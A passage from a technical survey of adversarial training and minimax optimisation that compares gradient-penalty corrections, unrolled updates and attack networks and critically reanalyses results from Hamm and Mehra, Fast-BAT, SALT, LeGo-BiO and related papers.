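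They proved that with small enough steps, the method converges to a local Nash equilibrium from any nearby starting point, if the matrix of second derivatives that governs the two players' movement is invertible. A larger γ reduces the ratio of rotation to attraction around the equilibrium, which permits larger steps. On eight clusters of points, ordinary simultaneous training jumped between clusters for 20,000 steps, while consensus optimisation with γ = 10 converged. On CIFAR-10, it kept both players' losses almost constant during training and scored slightly higher than alternating updates on an automatic measure of image quality. They acknowledge that the local theory doesn't explain the constant losses, and they found the method less stable for deeper networks.

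Penalising gradients can also make training converge to a bad point, because gradients are zero at both minima and maxima. One example is f(θ, φ) = θφ + φ²/2. At θ = 0, the loss that the attacker is trying to raise is lowest at φ = 0, so any move would help the attacker, and ordinary descent-ascent leaves the origin. But with very small steps, consensus optimisation converges to the origin if γ is greater than 1/3. Hamm and Mehra's sensitivity penalty, which applies to the classifier alone, does the same if γ is greater than 1. The classifier then trains at a loss of zero, although an attacker limited to values between −1 and 1 could raise the loss to 0.5. Mescheder and colleagues warn about this problem for large γ, and the example shows that it also affects Hamm and Mehra's penalty.

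Random batches introduce a bias, because the squared norm of a noisy gradient is on average larger than the squared norm of the true gradient by the noise's variance. The penalty therefore also discourages variation between batches. The bias is inversely proportional to the batch size, and subtracting an estimate of the variance removes it. The same bias arises with an attack network, whose gradient is an average over the images in a batch, but not with separate perturbations, because each image supplies the exact gradient for its own perturbation.

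### Follow-the-ridge

Wang, Zhang and Ba (2019), in *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally*, put the correction in the other player's update. In their method, follow-the-ridge, the outer player takes an ordinary descent step. The inner player takes its ascent step plus a term that accounts for the outer player's move. *Generative modeling using evolved quantum Boltzmann machines* (2025), which adopts the method for a quantum generative model, writes out the update. In the notation used here it is

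φ_new = φ + σ · f_φ + λ · (f_φφ)⁻¹ · f_φθ · f_θ.

The last term follows from the implicit gradient. If the attacker is at its best reply and the classifier moves by −λf_θ, the best reply shifts by approximately this last term. The "ridge" is the set of these best replies. Unrolling adjusts the classifier's update for the attacker's future response, while follow-the-ridge adjusts the attacker's update for the classifier's step.

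Wang and colleagues proved that the method converges locally to local minimax points and only to those. This suits robust training better than convergence to Nash equilibria, since a minimax point needn't be an equilibrium. But the update needs the inverse of f_φφ, which doesn't exist at the solution of the one-number game or the Dirac-GAN, and ReLU classifiers have a similar problem.

The updates can be compared directly on the example f = −θ² + 5θφ − φ², whose solution is a minimax point but not a saddle point. The last column gives an independent calculation of the largest absolute eigenvalue of each update. The calculation uses simultaneous updates, step sizes of 0.1, one unrolled step, η = 0.1 and, for consensus optimisation, γ = 0.2. An update converges if its value is below 1.

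| Method | Player whose update changes | General guarantee | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain descent-ascent | Neither | None for this game at equal step sizes | 1.10 |
| Unrolled GAN | Outer | No convergence theorem | 0.87 |
| Nagarajan and Kolter's penalty | Outer | Local convergence to certain GAN equilibria | 0.84 |
| Consensus optimisation | Both | Local convergence to Nash equilibria | 0.48 |
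| Follow-the-ridge | Inner | Local convergence to minimax points only | 0.80 |

With any of the four corrections, the updates converge here instead of diverging. Consensus optimisation converges fastest, even though its theorem doesn't apply to the point it reaches. The ranking is weak evidence about other games, because it depends on the chosen weights and the function is quadratic.

### Penalties hidden in the step size

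Finite steps also have an effect that resembles a gradient penalty. Rosca and colleagues (2021) analysed this effect, which they call discretisation drift, for two-player games. The idea is to look for a slightly different game in which continuously moving players would follow the path that the discrete steps actually take. For simultaneous updates with the same step size h in a zero-sum game, expanding to the next order in h gives the modified loss

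f + (h/4)‖f_θ‖² − (h/4)‖f_φ‖².

The classifier descends this loss, so the last term pushes it to make the attacker's gradient larger, while the sensitivity penalty pushes it to make that gradient smaller. The attacker is also pushed to make the classifier's gradient larger. In the one-number game, the push on each player toward a larger opposing gradient causes the outward spiral. A penalty on the classifier with γ = h cancels the combined effect, which is why the pair cycled at γ = σ.

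With alternating updates, the term that links the second player's movement to the first player's gradient changes sign, so the two effects offset each other in that game. The drift analysis doesn't guarantee convergence, but it gives another reason the penalty could help even when it doesn't accurately predict the attacker's next move. Part of the penalty's effect may be to undo an error caused by the step size.

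### What GANs use now

Modern GANs generally rely on a different penalty. R1, which Mescheder and colleagues proposed in their work on the Dirac-GAN, subtracts

(γ/2) · average of ‖∇ₓD(x)‖² over real images x

from the discriminator's objective, where D(x) is the discriminator's score before its conversion into a probability. In the Dirac-GAN, the gradient is just the slope φ. The penalty pulls this slope back towards zero, so the discriminator stops pushing once the generator reaches the data. StyleGAN2, a widely used image generator from 2019, trains with R1. R3GAN, which Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues introduced in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025), combines R1 with the same penalty on generated images and a loss that compares real and generated images in pairs. Neither uses an unrolled discriminator.

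R1 and the sensitivity penalty look almost identical when the attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each image, since both penalise a classifier's gradient with respect to pixels. But R1 restrains the inner player, whereas the sensitivity penalty changes the outer player's loss to account for the inner player's response. R1's success is therefore evidence that damping the discriminator helps GANs, but not that anticipating the attacker's response helps train a robust classifier.

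Unrolling can stabilise GANs, but Mescheder and colleagues noted in 2017 that it can be cumbersome to implement and produces a large model, because the software has to keep every unrolled step. Ghojogh and colleagues list unrolling among half a dozen remedies for mode collapse, alongside Wasserstein GANs and changes to the discriminator's input. The technique has remained more useful where the inner steps are part of the problem, as in hyperparameter optimisation and the language-model training of Zuo and colleagues.

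## Does the correction make classifiers more robust?

Testing whether the correction makes classifiers more robust requires two training runs that differ only in the correction, and an attack strong enough to reveal any difference in robustness between the resulting networks. Hamm and Mehra trained such pairs but tested them only with FGSM and attack networks. Later researchers used stronger tests, but the methods they compared also differ in other ways.

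### Eighty rounds of attack and retraining

The first experiment involves no correction. Hamm and Mehra repeated the cycle of FGSM attack and retraining from the first section for 80 rounds on MNIST, at each of four budgets from 0.1 to 0.4 on their pixel scale. The error rates were:

| Budget | Undefended network | After 1 round, new attack | After 80 rounds, new attack | After 80 rounds, first attack |
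|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 43.5% | 11.7% | 2.8% |
| 0.2 | 93.3% | 81.6% | 13.1% | 8.7% |
| 0.3 | 98.3% | 89.2% | 4.3% | 35.2% |
| 0.4 | 98.5% | 89.8% | 3.1% | 68.8% |

One round of retraining gave little protection against a new attack at any budget. After 80 rounds, new attacks did much less damage, and Hamm and Mehra describe the final network as moderately robust.

That description is too favorable at the two larger budgets. At a budget of 0.4, FGSM no longer worked as an attack when it used the final network's own gradient. The network misclassified only 3.1% of the images altered this way, but 68.8% of the images altered to fool the original, undefended network. An attacker who knows the final network's weights can use either set of images, so the network's true error is at least 68.8%.

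### Adding the penalty to FGSM training

Hamm and Mehra then trained networks for 100,000 iterations, alternating between computing a new FGSM attack and updating the classifier. They trained with and without the sensitivity penalty under the same conditions, and call the version with the penalty Minimax-Grad. In the table, "own attack" is FGSM computed for the network under test. "Worst attack" is the most damaging of that attack and three others, which they computed earlier for networks from the 80-round experiment.

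| Budget | Own attack, no penalty | Own attack, penalty | Worst attack, no penalty | Worst attack, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 2.7% | 15.7% | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 3.4% | 3.6% | 13.0% | 14.4% |
| 0.4 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 35.5% | 22.1% |

Under its own attack, the penalised network did slightly worse at three budgets and slightly better at the fourth. The penalty looks more useful in the worst-attack columns, where it lowered the error at every budget except 0.3. But all of those errors except the 2.5% come from attacks on other networks, so they depend on which old attacks Hamm and Mehra kept. They consider the penalised version better overall but acknowledge the difference isn't large.

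The paper gives one error rate per setting and doesn't measure how much it varies between runs. At a budget of 0.1, the second round's attack is by definition the new attack on the once-retrained network, yet the paper reports an error of 40.4% in one place and 43.5% in another. Because these two figures for the same setting differ by about three points, differences of a point or two between the penalised and unpenalised networks mean little.

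On CIFAR-10, the penalty made no consistent difference to a simple classifier with an error of 22.2% on clean images. The classifier's error under its own FGSM attack was lower with the penalty than without it at budgets of 0.06 (45.3% against 48.9%) and 0.08 (46.2% against 48.5%), but higher at 0.05 (48.1% against 45.6%) and 0.07 (48.7% against 48.5%). At the two largest budgets, 40 rounds of plain retraining gave a lower worst-attack error (42.3% and 42.2%) than training with the penalty (49.7% and 46.4%), although Hamm and Mehra write that Minimax-Grad outperforms the other defences on this dataset too.

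These CIFAR-10 budgets are hard to compare with those in other papers. Hamm and Mehra divided each image's pixel values by their standard deviation, cut them off at two standard deviations and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. A budget of 0.05 is therefore a tenth of the image's standard deviation, so it allows larger changes in images with more contrast. For an image whose pixels have a standard deviation of 60 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 0.05 allows a change of 6 and a budget of 0.08 nearly 10.

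### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients, occurs when a network has adversarial examples but its gradient is of little use to an attacker trying to find them. The network then looks robust under gradient-based attacks, although it is not.

This can happen when the gradient points the wrong way. Suppose a change δ to one pixel alters the loss by 10δ³ − 0.1δ, and the budget is 0.4. The slope at δ = 0 is −0.1, so FGSM lowers the pixel by 0.4, which reduces the loss by 0.6. Raising the pixel by 0.4 would have increased the loss by 0.6. An attack that takes small steps from the clean image does little better, because it stops at a minor peak near δ = −0.06, so the attacker has to try other starting points.

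The gradient can also become too small to use, for example when a defence scales up the logits, which the sensitivity penalty encourages. Take a logistic-regression classifier whose weight vector has length 1, and an altered image that it classifies correctly with a score of 2. The loss gradient at that image has length 0.12. Multiplying the weights and the bias by 5 leaves all the classifier's decisions unchanged but reduces the gradient's length to about 0.0002 and the penalty by a factor of more than 250,000. Training can therefore reduce the penalty just by making the classifier more confident. A small gradient doesn't weaken FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign, unless the gradient rounds to zero. An attack that takes plain gradient steps would barely change the image.

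Some checks for masking compare the effects of different attacks. An attack computed for the network itself should do at least as much damage as one borrowed from another network, because an attacker who knows the network can always reuse images that fooled the other one. More steps shouldn't make an attack weaker, and a random search shouldn't find errors that a gradient attack missed. Hamm and Mehra's FGSM-trained networks fail the first check at most budgets, with or without the penalty.

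Hamm and Mehra trained a new attack network against each finished classifier, and the error of the penalised, FGSM-trained classifier rose to 49.8%, 95.6%, 100% and 100% at the four MNIST budgets. Under its own FGSM attack, its error at a budget of 0.4 had been 2.6%. They conclude that attack networks are a different class of attack from gradient-based ones. But the gap could also plausibly arise because one FGSM step is a poor attack on a network trained to resist it. Testing with multi-step PGD would have helped to distinguish these explanations. They produced sample images with an iterative version of FGSM but report no error rates for it.

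They also didn't test FGSM training without the penalty against an attack network. The only available comparison is with the network from the 80-round experiment, whose errors were 78.6%, 100%, 88.7% and 100%. The penalised network did better at the two smaller budgets and worse at 0.3.

### Training against an attack network

Hamm and Mehra also trained classifiers against an attack network, which suits the derivation of the penalty better than FGSM does. They did this with and without the penalty, then tested each classifier with FGSM and with a newly trained attack network:

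| Data and budget | Attack network, no penalty | Attack network, penalty | FGSM, no penalty | FGSM, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 1.6% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 15.8% | 11.6% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 89.7% | 36.4% | 33.4% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.05 | 23.8% | 23.9% | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.06 | 25.5% | 24.8% | 74.3% | 73.3% |
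| CIFAR-10, 0.07 | 25.7% | 25.6% | 74.3% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.08 | 25.8% | 26.6% | 77.1% | 77.5% |

The best evidence for the penalty in their experiments is the MNIST result at 0.4, where it cut the error from 89.7% to 36.4% and also lowered the error under FGSM. At 0.3 the gain was small, and at 0.1 and 0.2 the larger of the penalised classifier's two errors was about a percentage point higher than the unpenalised classifier's. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers with and without the penalty performed almost the same.

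Guessing among ten classes would give an error of about 90%, so training at 0.4 without the penalty, which gave 89.7%, apparently failed altogether. The penalty may have prevented this by damping a cycle between the two players, as it does in the one-number game, or one run may just have gone badly. Hamm and Mehra tested only the final networks, but a cycling classifier can alternate between robust and defenceless during training. Testing several checkpoints from several runs would show which explanation is right.

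Even with the penalty, the result at a budget of 0.4, or 0.2 on the zero-to-one scale, is poor by later standards. The MNIST network mentioned in the first section has a proven accuracy of at least 93.32% under every possible attack at the larger budget of 0.3 on the same scale. The penalty therefore improved a weak training method, which is little evidence of how much it would improve a strong one.

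On MNIST, training against the attack network also gave good protection from FGSM, so Hamm and Mehra inferred that the attack network can produce some of the same attacks as FGSM. On CIFAR-10, the trained classifiers' errors under the attack network were only a few points above the clean error, but FGSM fooled them nearly as easily as it fooled the undefended network. Hamm and Mehra propose training against whichever of several attack types is currently the most damaging, but leave this for future work because of the computation it needs.

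The FGSM results for MNIST also have a labelling problem. When Hamm and Mehra compare FGSM with attack networks, they describe the FGSM attack as computed for the classifier under test, but the figures for the FGSM-trained classifiers are those of the worst attack from the earlier experiment. For example, the penalised network at 0.4 has an error of 22.1% in this comparison but had 2.6% under its own attack. It is therefore uncertain which FGSM attacks produced the last two columns of the MNIST rows above. The errors under attack networks aren't affected.

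The size of the penalty is another reason for doubt. In the derivation, its weight γ equals the attacker's step size σ, or 2σ in the algorithm as printed. Hamm and Mehra used γ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001 for the attack network. They trained that network with Adam, which divides each gradient by its recent size. When gradients are small, its steps are much larger than those of plain gradient updates with the same learning rate, so the mismatch isn't necessarily a factor of a thousand. But there is no evidence that γ = 1 matches the attacker's actual steps, and they tried no other value. The benefit at 0.4 could therefore come from anticipating the attacker or simply from a large penalty on its gradient.

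Masking remains possible here as well. The penalty minimises the attacker's gradient, and the attack network that Hamm and Mehra used for testing learns from the same kind of gradient. If the penalty made the gradient uninformative, the new attack network would train badly and the classifier would look more robust than it is. The lower error under FGSM is some evidence against the simplest form of masking, because FGSM doesn't use the gradient's size, but it still depends on the gradient's direction. Hamm and Mehra could have easily tested for masking by running the attack network that caused 89.7% errors in the unpenalised classifier against the penalised one.

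### The correction in language models

Zuo and colleagues designed SALT (Stackelberg Adversarial Regularization) to improve language models on ordinary text. The attacker perturbs the word embeddings to maximise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after the perturbation. The model minimises its usual loss on the clean text plus a multiple of this divergence.

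The correction can be large in this setup. Suppose the embedding is a single number and δ is a small perturbation. The divergence is roughly cδ²/2, where c depends on θ, because it is zero and flat at δ = 0. One plain gradient step of size σ takes δ to (1 + σc)δ, after which the divergence is

c(1 + σc)²δ²/2.

Differentiating this with respect to c while holding the new perturbation constant gives a fraction (1 + σc)/(1 + 3σc) of the full gradient. This fraction is one half at σc = 1 and approaches one third for large σc, as long as the budget doesn't limit the perturbation. The correction can therefore supply up to two thirds of the gradient of the adversarial term. In this one-dimensional case it changes only the gradient's length, which giving the adversarial term more weight could also do, but with many dimensions it also changes the direction.

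The closest competing method is SMART, which uses the same kind of adversarial term without the correction. Translation quality below is in BLEU, a score for the overlap between a machine translation and a human one. For GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the researchers fine-tuned the pre-trained language model BERT-base.

| Test | No adversarial training | SMART | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|
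| English to Vietnamese | 30.3 | 31.5 | 32.8 |
| German to English | 34.7 | 35.5 | 36.8 |
| French to English | 38.2 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| English to German | 28.4 | 29.1 | 29.6 |
| GLUE, average score | 81.5 | 83.8 | 84.5 |
| Adversarial NLI, accuracy | 46.8% | 47.8% | 49.3% |

SALT did best in every row, and the first three rows are averages of three runs. Within GLUE, SALT mostly beat SMART by 0.2 to 2 points, but SMART was ahead by 0.2 points on a version of the inference task MNLI with unfamiliar kinds of text. SALT also tolerated strong perturbations better. When Zuo and colleagues raised the perturbation budget from 0.01 to 0.5 on the German-English task, SMART's translations got steadily worse, while the quality of SALT's was stable over a wide range of budgets.

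These results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of the correction. SMART also uses proximal-point optimisation, which discourages each update from moving the model too far, and its GLUE scores come from the original SMART paper, not a new run. The obvious control would be SALT with the same settings but without the correction. Zuo and colleagues found that using more than one or two unrolled steps made little difference, so this control would have taken little extra computation.

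Only the last row of the table, Adversarial NLI, concerns robustness. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and this dataset contains about 163,000 examples that people collected by trying to fool a language model. Every model is tested on the same examples, so the test resembles evaluating an image classifier on adversarial examples made for a different network. It doesn't measure what an attacker could do with access to SALT's weights.

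Zuo and colleagues expect the correction to work better in their method than in GANs. They cite several later studies which found that unrolling doesn't necessarily improve GAN training. They attribute this to the discriminator's very large number of weights, which makes the unrolled gradients noisy. An embedding perturbation has far fewer variables. By that reasoning, the correction should also help more against separate image perturbations than against an attack network. Hamm and Mehra's largest gain came with an attack network, but the two projects differ in so many other ways that this is weak evidence against the explanation.

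### Fast-BAT under stronger tests

Zhang and colleagues used AutoAttack to test image classifiers trained with Fast-BAT. In their main experiments, they trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs and averaged the results over ten runs. They always used the same budget for testing as for training. "Fast" is Wong and colleagues' single-step method with a random start. "Gradient alignment" adds a term to Fast that makes the loss gradient at the clean image agree with the gradient at a randomly altered one.

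| Training | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 82.39% | 41.87% | 44.15% | 12.49% |
| Fast with gradient alignment | 79.71% | 43.24% | 58.29% | 17.97% |
| PGD with 2 steps | 81.97% | 41.73% | 68.04% | 15.40% |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97% | 45.19% | 68.16% | 18.79% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 81.43% | 47.05% | 61.55% | 22.99% |

At 8/255, Fast-BAT was 3.3 points more robust than fast training but 2.4 points less accurate on clean images. It was also more robust by 2.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.3 points on Tiny-ImageNet, also under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, against a 50-step PGD attack at 2/255, it was more robust by 1.2 points. The gains are consistent, and gradient masking is unlikely to explain them because AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack.

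Zhang and colleagues also checked for masking by attacking their networks with adversarial examples made for three conventionally trained networks. Fast-BAT kept 78.0% to 79.9% accuracy on these examples, compared with 48.7% under PGD computed for the network itself, so it passes the check that Hamm and Mehra's networks failed. But the examples barely lowered Fast-BAT's accuracy from its clean accuracy of 79.97%. Many masked networks would also pass such a weak test, so the AutoAttack results are more convincing.

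The comparison with fast training didn't use equal training times, since an epoch took about 2.7 times as long with Fast-BAT. That is enough time for about five backward passes per update instead of two, so adversarial training without the correction could use four attacker steps. Zhang and colleagues tested adversarial training with two steps and with seven, and Fast-BAT's robustness lies between those results. Four-step training might well match it.

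In the reported timings, Fast-BAT took 20.5 minutes in total, compared with 121.5 for 7-step PGD and 7.7 for fast training. Based on the number of backward passes, however, 7-step PGD should take about four times as long as fast training, or 31 minutes. Each baseline kept its original settings, so part of the reported difference may come from a slower implementation of 7-step PGD.

### What in Fast-BAT makes the difference?

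Fast-BAT changes fast training in three ways. The attacker takes a plain gradient step instead of a sign step, it starts from a point chosen by an earlier gradient step, and the classifier's update includes the correction. Zhang and colleagues report no run that makes the first two changes and leaves out the third. They did vary the starting point at 16/255, with the correction always included:

| Method and starting point | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
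|---|---|---|
| Fast-BAT, plain gradient step | 68.16% | 27.69% |
| Fast-BAT, uniformly random | 43.42% | 21.25% |
| Fast-BAT, sign step | 75.30% | 19.42% |
| Fast-BAT, random corner of the budget | 62.19% | 16.5% |
| Fast training, uniformly random | 44.15% | 21.83% |

With a uniformly random start, which fast training also uses, Fast-BAT did no better than fast training and suffered catastrophic overfitting. The correction and the plain attacker step therefore gave no benefit by themselves at this budget, and the choice of starting point mattered a great deal. The correction may still help once the starting point is good, but testing that would take another experiment with the better start and no correction.

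A second experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues varied the correction's learning rate, probably doesn't provide the missing evidence. Robust accuracy rose from 21.42% to 27.69% as they lowered the learning rate, then dropped to 20.53% at the lowest value. But the first three of the four robust accuracies are identical to those from another experiment, in which they varied the attacker's step size and adjusted the correction's learning rate to keep its overall weight the same. The two experiments probably share those runs. If so, the changes in accuracy come from the attacker's step size, and the correction's overall weight hardly varied.

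They also tried a more exact correction that accounts for the curvature of the loss with respect to the pixels. It raised accuracy under PGD from 48.83% to 49.13% at 8/255 and from 27.69% to 27.82% at 16/255, but made each epoch about a third longer. The differences were similarly small for networks with smooth activation functions, where this curvature should matter more. Such small differences would be surprising if anticipating the attacker were the main source of Fast-BAT's robustness, though the correction may have had too little weight for a more exact version to matter.

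Zhang and colleagues justify the correction theoretically by arguing that it doesn't generally vanish when a budget limits the attacker, even if both players compete over the same loss. This is wrong under a max-norm budget if the attacker has reached a maximum of the actual loss, as explained in the discussion of Danskin's theorem. Fast-BAT's correction is nonzero because its attacker takes a single step and stops short of the maximum. A stronger attacker would shrink the correction and also make the classifier more robust, as the results for 7-step PGD suggest.

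Fast-BAT's resistance to catastrophic overfitting doesn't show that the correction makes classifiers more robust either. Fast-BAT avoided the collapse at 16/255 without an extra regularisation term, whereas fast training collapsed above 8/255 unless the researchers stopped it early. But 2-step PGD with random starts, which has no correction, also resisted the collapse in their experiments.

### Estimating the correction from outside

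LeGo-BiO is the method of Qiu and colleagues that estimates the correction by rerunning the attack. They trained the same kind of 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 10/255 and tested it with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| LeGo-BiO | 77.18% | 39.08% |
| Fast-BAT | 76.04% | 39.84% |
| Fast with gradient alignment | 71.40% | 36.44% |
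| Fast | 73.34% | 32.56% |

The two methods with a correction perform best, and Qiu and colleagues take this as support for modelling adversarial training as a problem with a leader and a follower. But the training conditions were unequal. LeGo-BiO used a learning rate that rises from zero to a maximum of 2.0 and falls again, while the other three methods used constant learning rates of 0.05 or 0.1. This puts fast training at a disadvantage, because much of its published performance depends on a rising and falling learning rate. LeGo-BiO also trained on PGD examples, while fast training used single-step ones. The comparison doesn't include PGD training with the same attack and learning rate as LeGo-BiO, which is the control needed to measure the effect of the correction. It also doesn't include AutoAttack.

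It is also unclear how Qiu and colleagues could have run the method as they describe it. The network has 11,172,170 parameters, so every full update needs more than 11 million attacks. With batches of 128, one epoch on CIFAR-10 takes about 390 updates, or more than four billion attacks. At a thousandth of a second per attack, that would take about 50 days. They suggest updating only a random subset of the parameters, but as future work, and they don't say how many attacks they ran when they describe the experiment.

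The estimates may be unreliable for this kind of attack. If PGD starts from a new random perturbation in each run, the difference between two runs mostly reflects the two starting points. Dividing that difference by a tiny change in one parameter produces a very large number that has little to do with the attacker's response. Fixing the random start avoids this problem, but not the jumps that sign steps cause. LeGo-BiO's results could therefore come mainly from training on PGD examples, which makes networks robust even without the correction.

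## Can a trained network play the attacker?

Training against PGD is slow because every attack starts from scratch. An attack network can instead learn what successful attacks have in common. Later attack networks are larger than Hamm and Mehra's and often receive more information about the classifier.

If g is the attack network and φ its weights, the perturbation for an image x is δ = g(x; φ). Training on a batch works as follows:

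1. The attack network produces a perturbation for every image.
2. The classifier computes its loss on the altered images.
3. A backward pass runs through the classifier to the pixels and on through the attack network, which gives the gradients for θ and φ.
4. The classifier takes a descent step and the attack network takes an ascent step.

By the chain rule, the gradient in φ is the average over the batch of

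(∂g/∂φ)ᵀ · ∇_δ L(θ, x + δ, y).

The attack network therefore learns from the same pixel gradients that PGD follows. But all images share its weights, so a change in φ that strengthens one attack can weaken another. Suppose a perturbation δ changes the loss by δ on one single-pixel image and by −0.5δ on another. Using the same δ for both can raise the average loss by only 0.25ε, while separate perturbations can raise it by 0.75ε. If the attack network also receives each image's loss gradient, it can reach 0.75ε with a single weight, φ = ε, by applying the FGSM rule δ = φ · sign(gradient).

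### The main systems

Training a classifier against a generator of perturbations dates from around 2017. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) counts the Generative Adversarial Trainer of Lee and colleagues among the early defences of this type. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017), Baluja and Fischer trained networks to attack a fixed classifier. They proposed using such networks in adversarial training but didn't test this.

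*Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng and colleagues, 2020) trained classifiers against attack networks. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) also trained both the attacker and the classifier, but to obtain a strong attacker. *Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2018) kept PGD as the attacker and used a GAN to supply extra training images.

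| System | Attacker | Attacker's input | Limit on the change | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baluja and Fischer | Network | Image | Penalty on distance from the original | Attack network only |
| Jiang and colleagues | Network | Image, with or without its loss gradient | ε · tanh | Both players on each batch |
| Dong and colleagues | Network | Image and two loss gradients | ε · tanh | Simultaneous |
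| Bose and colleagues | Network | Image, label and a random category | Scaled tanh | Extragradient with Adam |
| Liu and Hsieh | PGD | Image and its loss gradients | Projection onto the budget | Generator and discriminator alternate |

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so multiplying its output by ε keeps every pixel change within the budget without clipping. But tanh flattens out near its limits. When a pixel's change reaches 0.99ε, the slope of tanh is about a fiftieth of its value at zero. If the classifier then changes so that the opposite perturbation would do more damage, the attack network may be slow to switch to it, whereas PGD steps don't shrink near the limits.

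The generator of Bose and colleagues has a different restriction. As they describe it, the network produces a value t between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the pixel changes by ε(t − x), where x is its clean value. This keeps the altered pixel in the valid range, but a mid-grey pixel, with x = 0.5, can change by at most ε/2 in either direction, which is half the budget.

Baluja and Fischer train a network to minimise a weighted sum of two distances, one between the original and altered images and the other between the classifier's output and a chosen wrong output. They set no fixed limit on how much the image can change. On MNIST, one of their networks made the classifier give the chosen wrong output on 69.1% of digits with the highest weight on image distance and 95.9% with the lowest. The digits were visibly more distorted at the lowest weight.

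### What the attack network needs to see

Jiang and colleagues compared three attack networks on CIFAR-10. The first received only the image, and the second also received the loss gradient at that image. The third used the same inputs as the second but ran twice, with the gradient recomputed in between. Dong and colleagues gave their network the loss gradients at the clean image and at its FGSM adversarial example.

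Dong and colleagues also trained the attack network to produce a probability distribution over perturbations instead of a single one. In one version, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each pixel. The program draws u from the corresponding normal distribution and sets δ = ε · tanh(u). The attacker maximises the average loss plus a small multiple of the distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. Without the entropy term, the attacker could maximise the average loss by putting all the probability on the single worst perturbation. In another version, the network turns random noise directly into a perturbation, as a GAN generator does.

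These are the CIFAR-10 results at budgets of about 8/255:

| Training | Tested by | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack network, image only | Jiang and colleagues | 94.53% | 0.01% | Not reported |
| Attack network with gradient | Jiang and colleagues | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% |
| Same network applied twice | Jiang and colleagues | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% |
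| Jiang and colleagues' method, retrained | Dong and colleagues | 88.15% | 48.55% | 47.14% |
| PGD with 7 steps | Dong and colleagues | 86.91% | 50.03% | 49.40% |
| Attack network, normal distribution | Dong and colleagues | 87.82% | 51.95% | 51.26% |
| Attack network, noise input | Dong and colleagues | 88.00% | 52.28% | 51.23% |

Training against an attack network that received only the image, without the gradient, gave no protection from PGD. The classifier's clean accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary network, so the classifier probably learned to handle the attack network's particular perturbations without changing much else. An image-only attack network can learn about the classifier only through its own weights, which change slowly. The gradient adds information about how the current classifier responds to the current image.

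Hamm and Mehra's CIFAR-10 classifiers resisted attack networks but not FGSM. This result fits this account, because those attack networks saw only the image and its label. A classifier that resists a trained attacker can therefore still be fooled by an attack computed for each image, even a one-step attack.

When the attacking network receives the gradient as input, much more of the classifier's robustness carries over to PGD attacks. The classifier that Jiang and colleagues trained against this network had 49.68% accuracy under the network's attack and 47.72% under 100-step PGD. The classifier trained against the two-step version had 52.71% accuracy under that version's attack and 52.12% under PGD.

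An attacker that takes the loss gradient as input also responds to changes in θ while its own weights stay fixed, because that gradient depends on θ. The gradient used to train the classifier then gains a second-derivative term, like the correction for one attacker step, but only if the program differentiates through the attacker's input instead of treating it as constant.

### Is this better than training against PGD?

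The CIFAR-10 gains that Jiang and colleagues report are hard to interpret because they used the published 47.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network instead of training their own PGD baseline. Dong and colleagues trained a new baseline and reached 50.03%, which removes most of the gradient-fed network's four-point lead. Dong and colleagues also could not reproduce the published results of the attack-network method. The classifier they trained with it, using their own settings, was less robust than their PGD baseline.

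The CIFAR-100 comparison is fairer because Jiang and colleagues trained that baseline themselves. Under a 100-step PGD attack, accuracy was 22.06% after PGD training, 26.69% after training with the gradient-fed attacker, and 29.75% after training with the two-step version.

Jiang and colleagues also report 80.87% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 when they combine an attack network with adversarial interpolation training, which constructs perturbations from the internal features of other images. This result should be checked with a stronger attack. Dong and colleagues found that feature scattering, another defence based on internal features, had 70.85% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 37.45% under an attack that moves an image's features towards those of another class.

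The distribution-based method has better evidence. Dong and colleagues counted an image as robust only if every attack in a varied set failed on it. By that measure, robust accuracy was 50.04% with the normal distribution and 49.81% with the noise input, compared with 48.26% for PGD training. An attack that uses only the classifier's outputs did less damage than the gradient attacks, so there was no sign of gradient masking.

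But the advantage shrank when they improved the baseline. With early stopping, a better-chosen weight penalty and a larger network, PGD training reached 54.20% accuracy against 100-step PGD, and the normal-distribution version reached 54.58%. A difference that small could come from chance variation between runs.

### What sharing weights gains and loses

Dong and colleagues' experiments show the effect of sharing weights most directly, because they also trained classifiers with a separately optimised distribution for each image. These classifiers had a robust accuracy of 50.56% against the full set of attacks, about half a point more than those trained with the shared network, but took almost ten times as long to train. Their training took nearly five times as long as PGD training, while training with the shared network took slightly more than half as long as PGD training.

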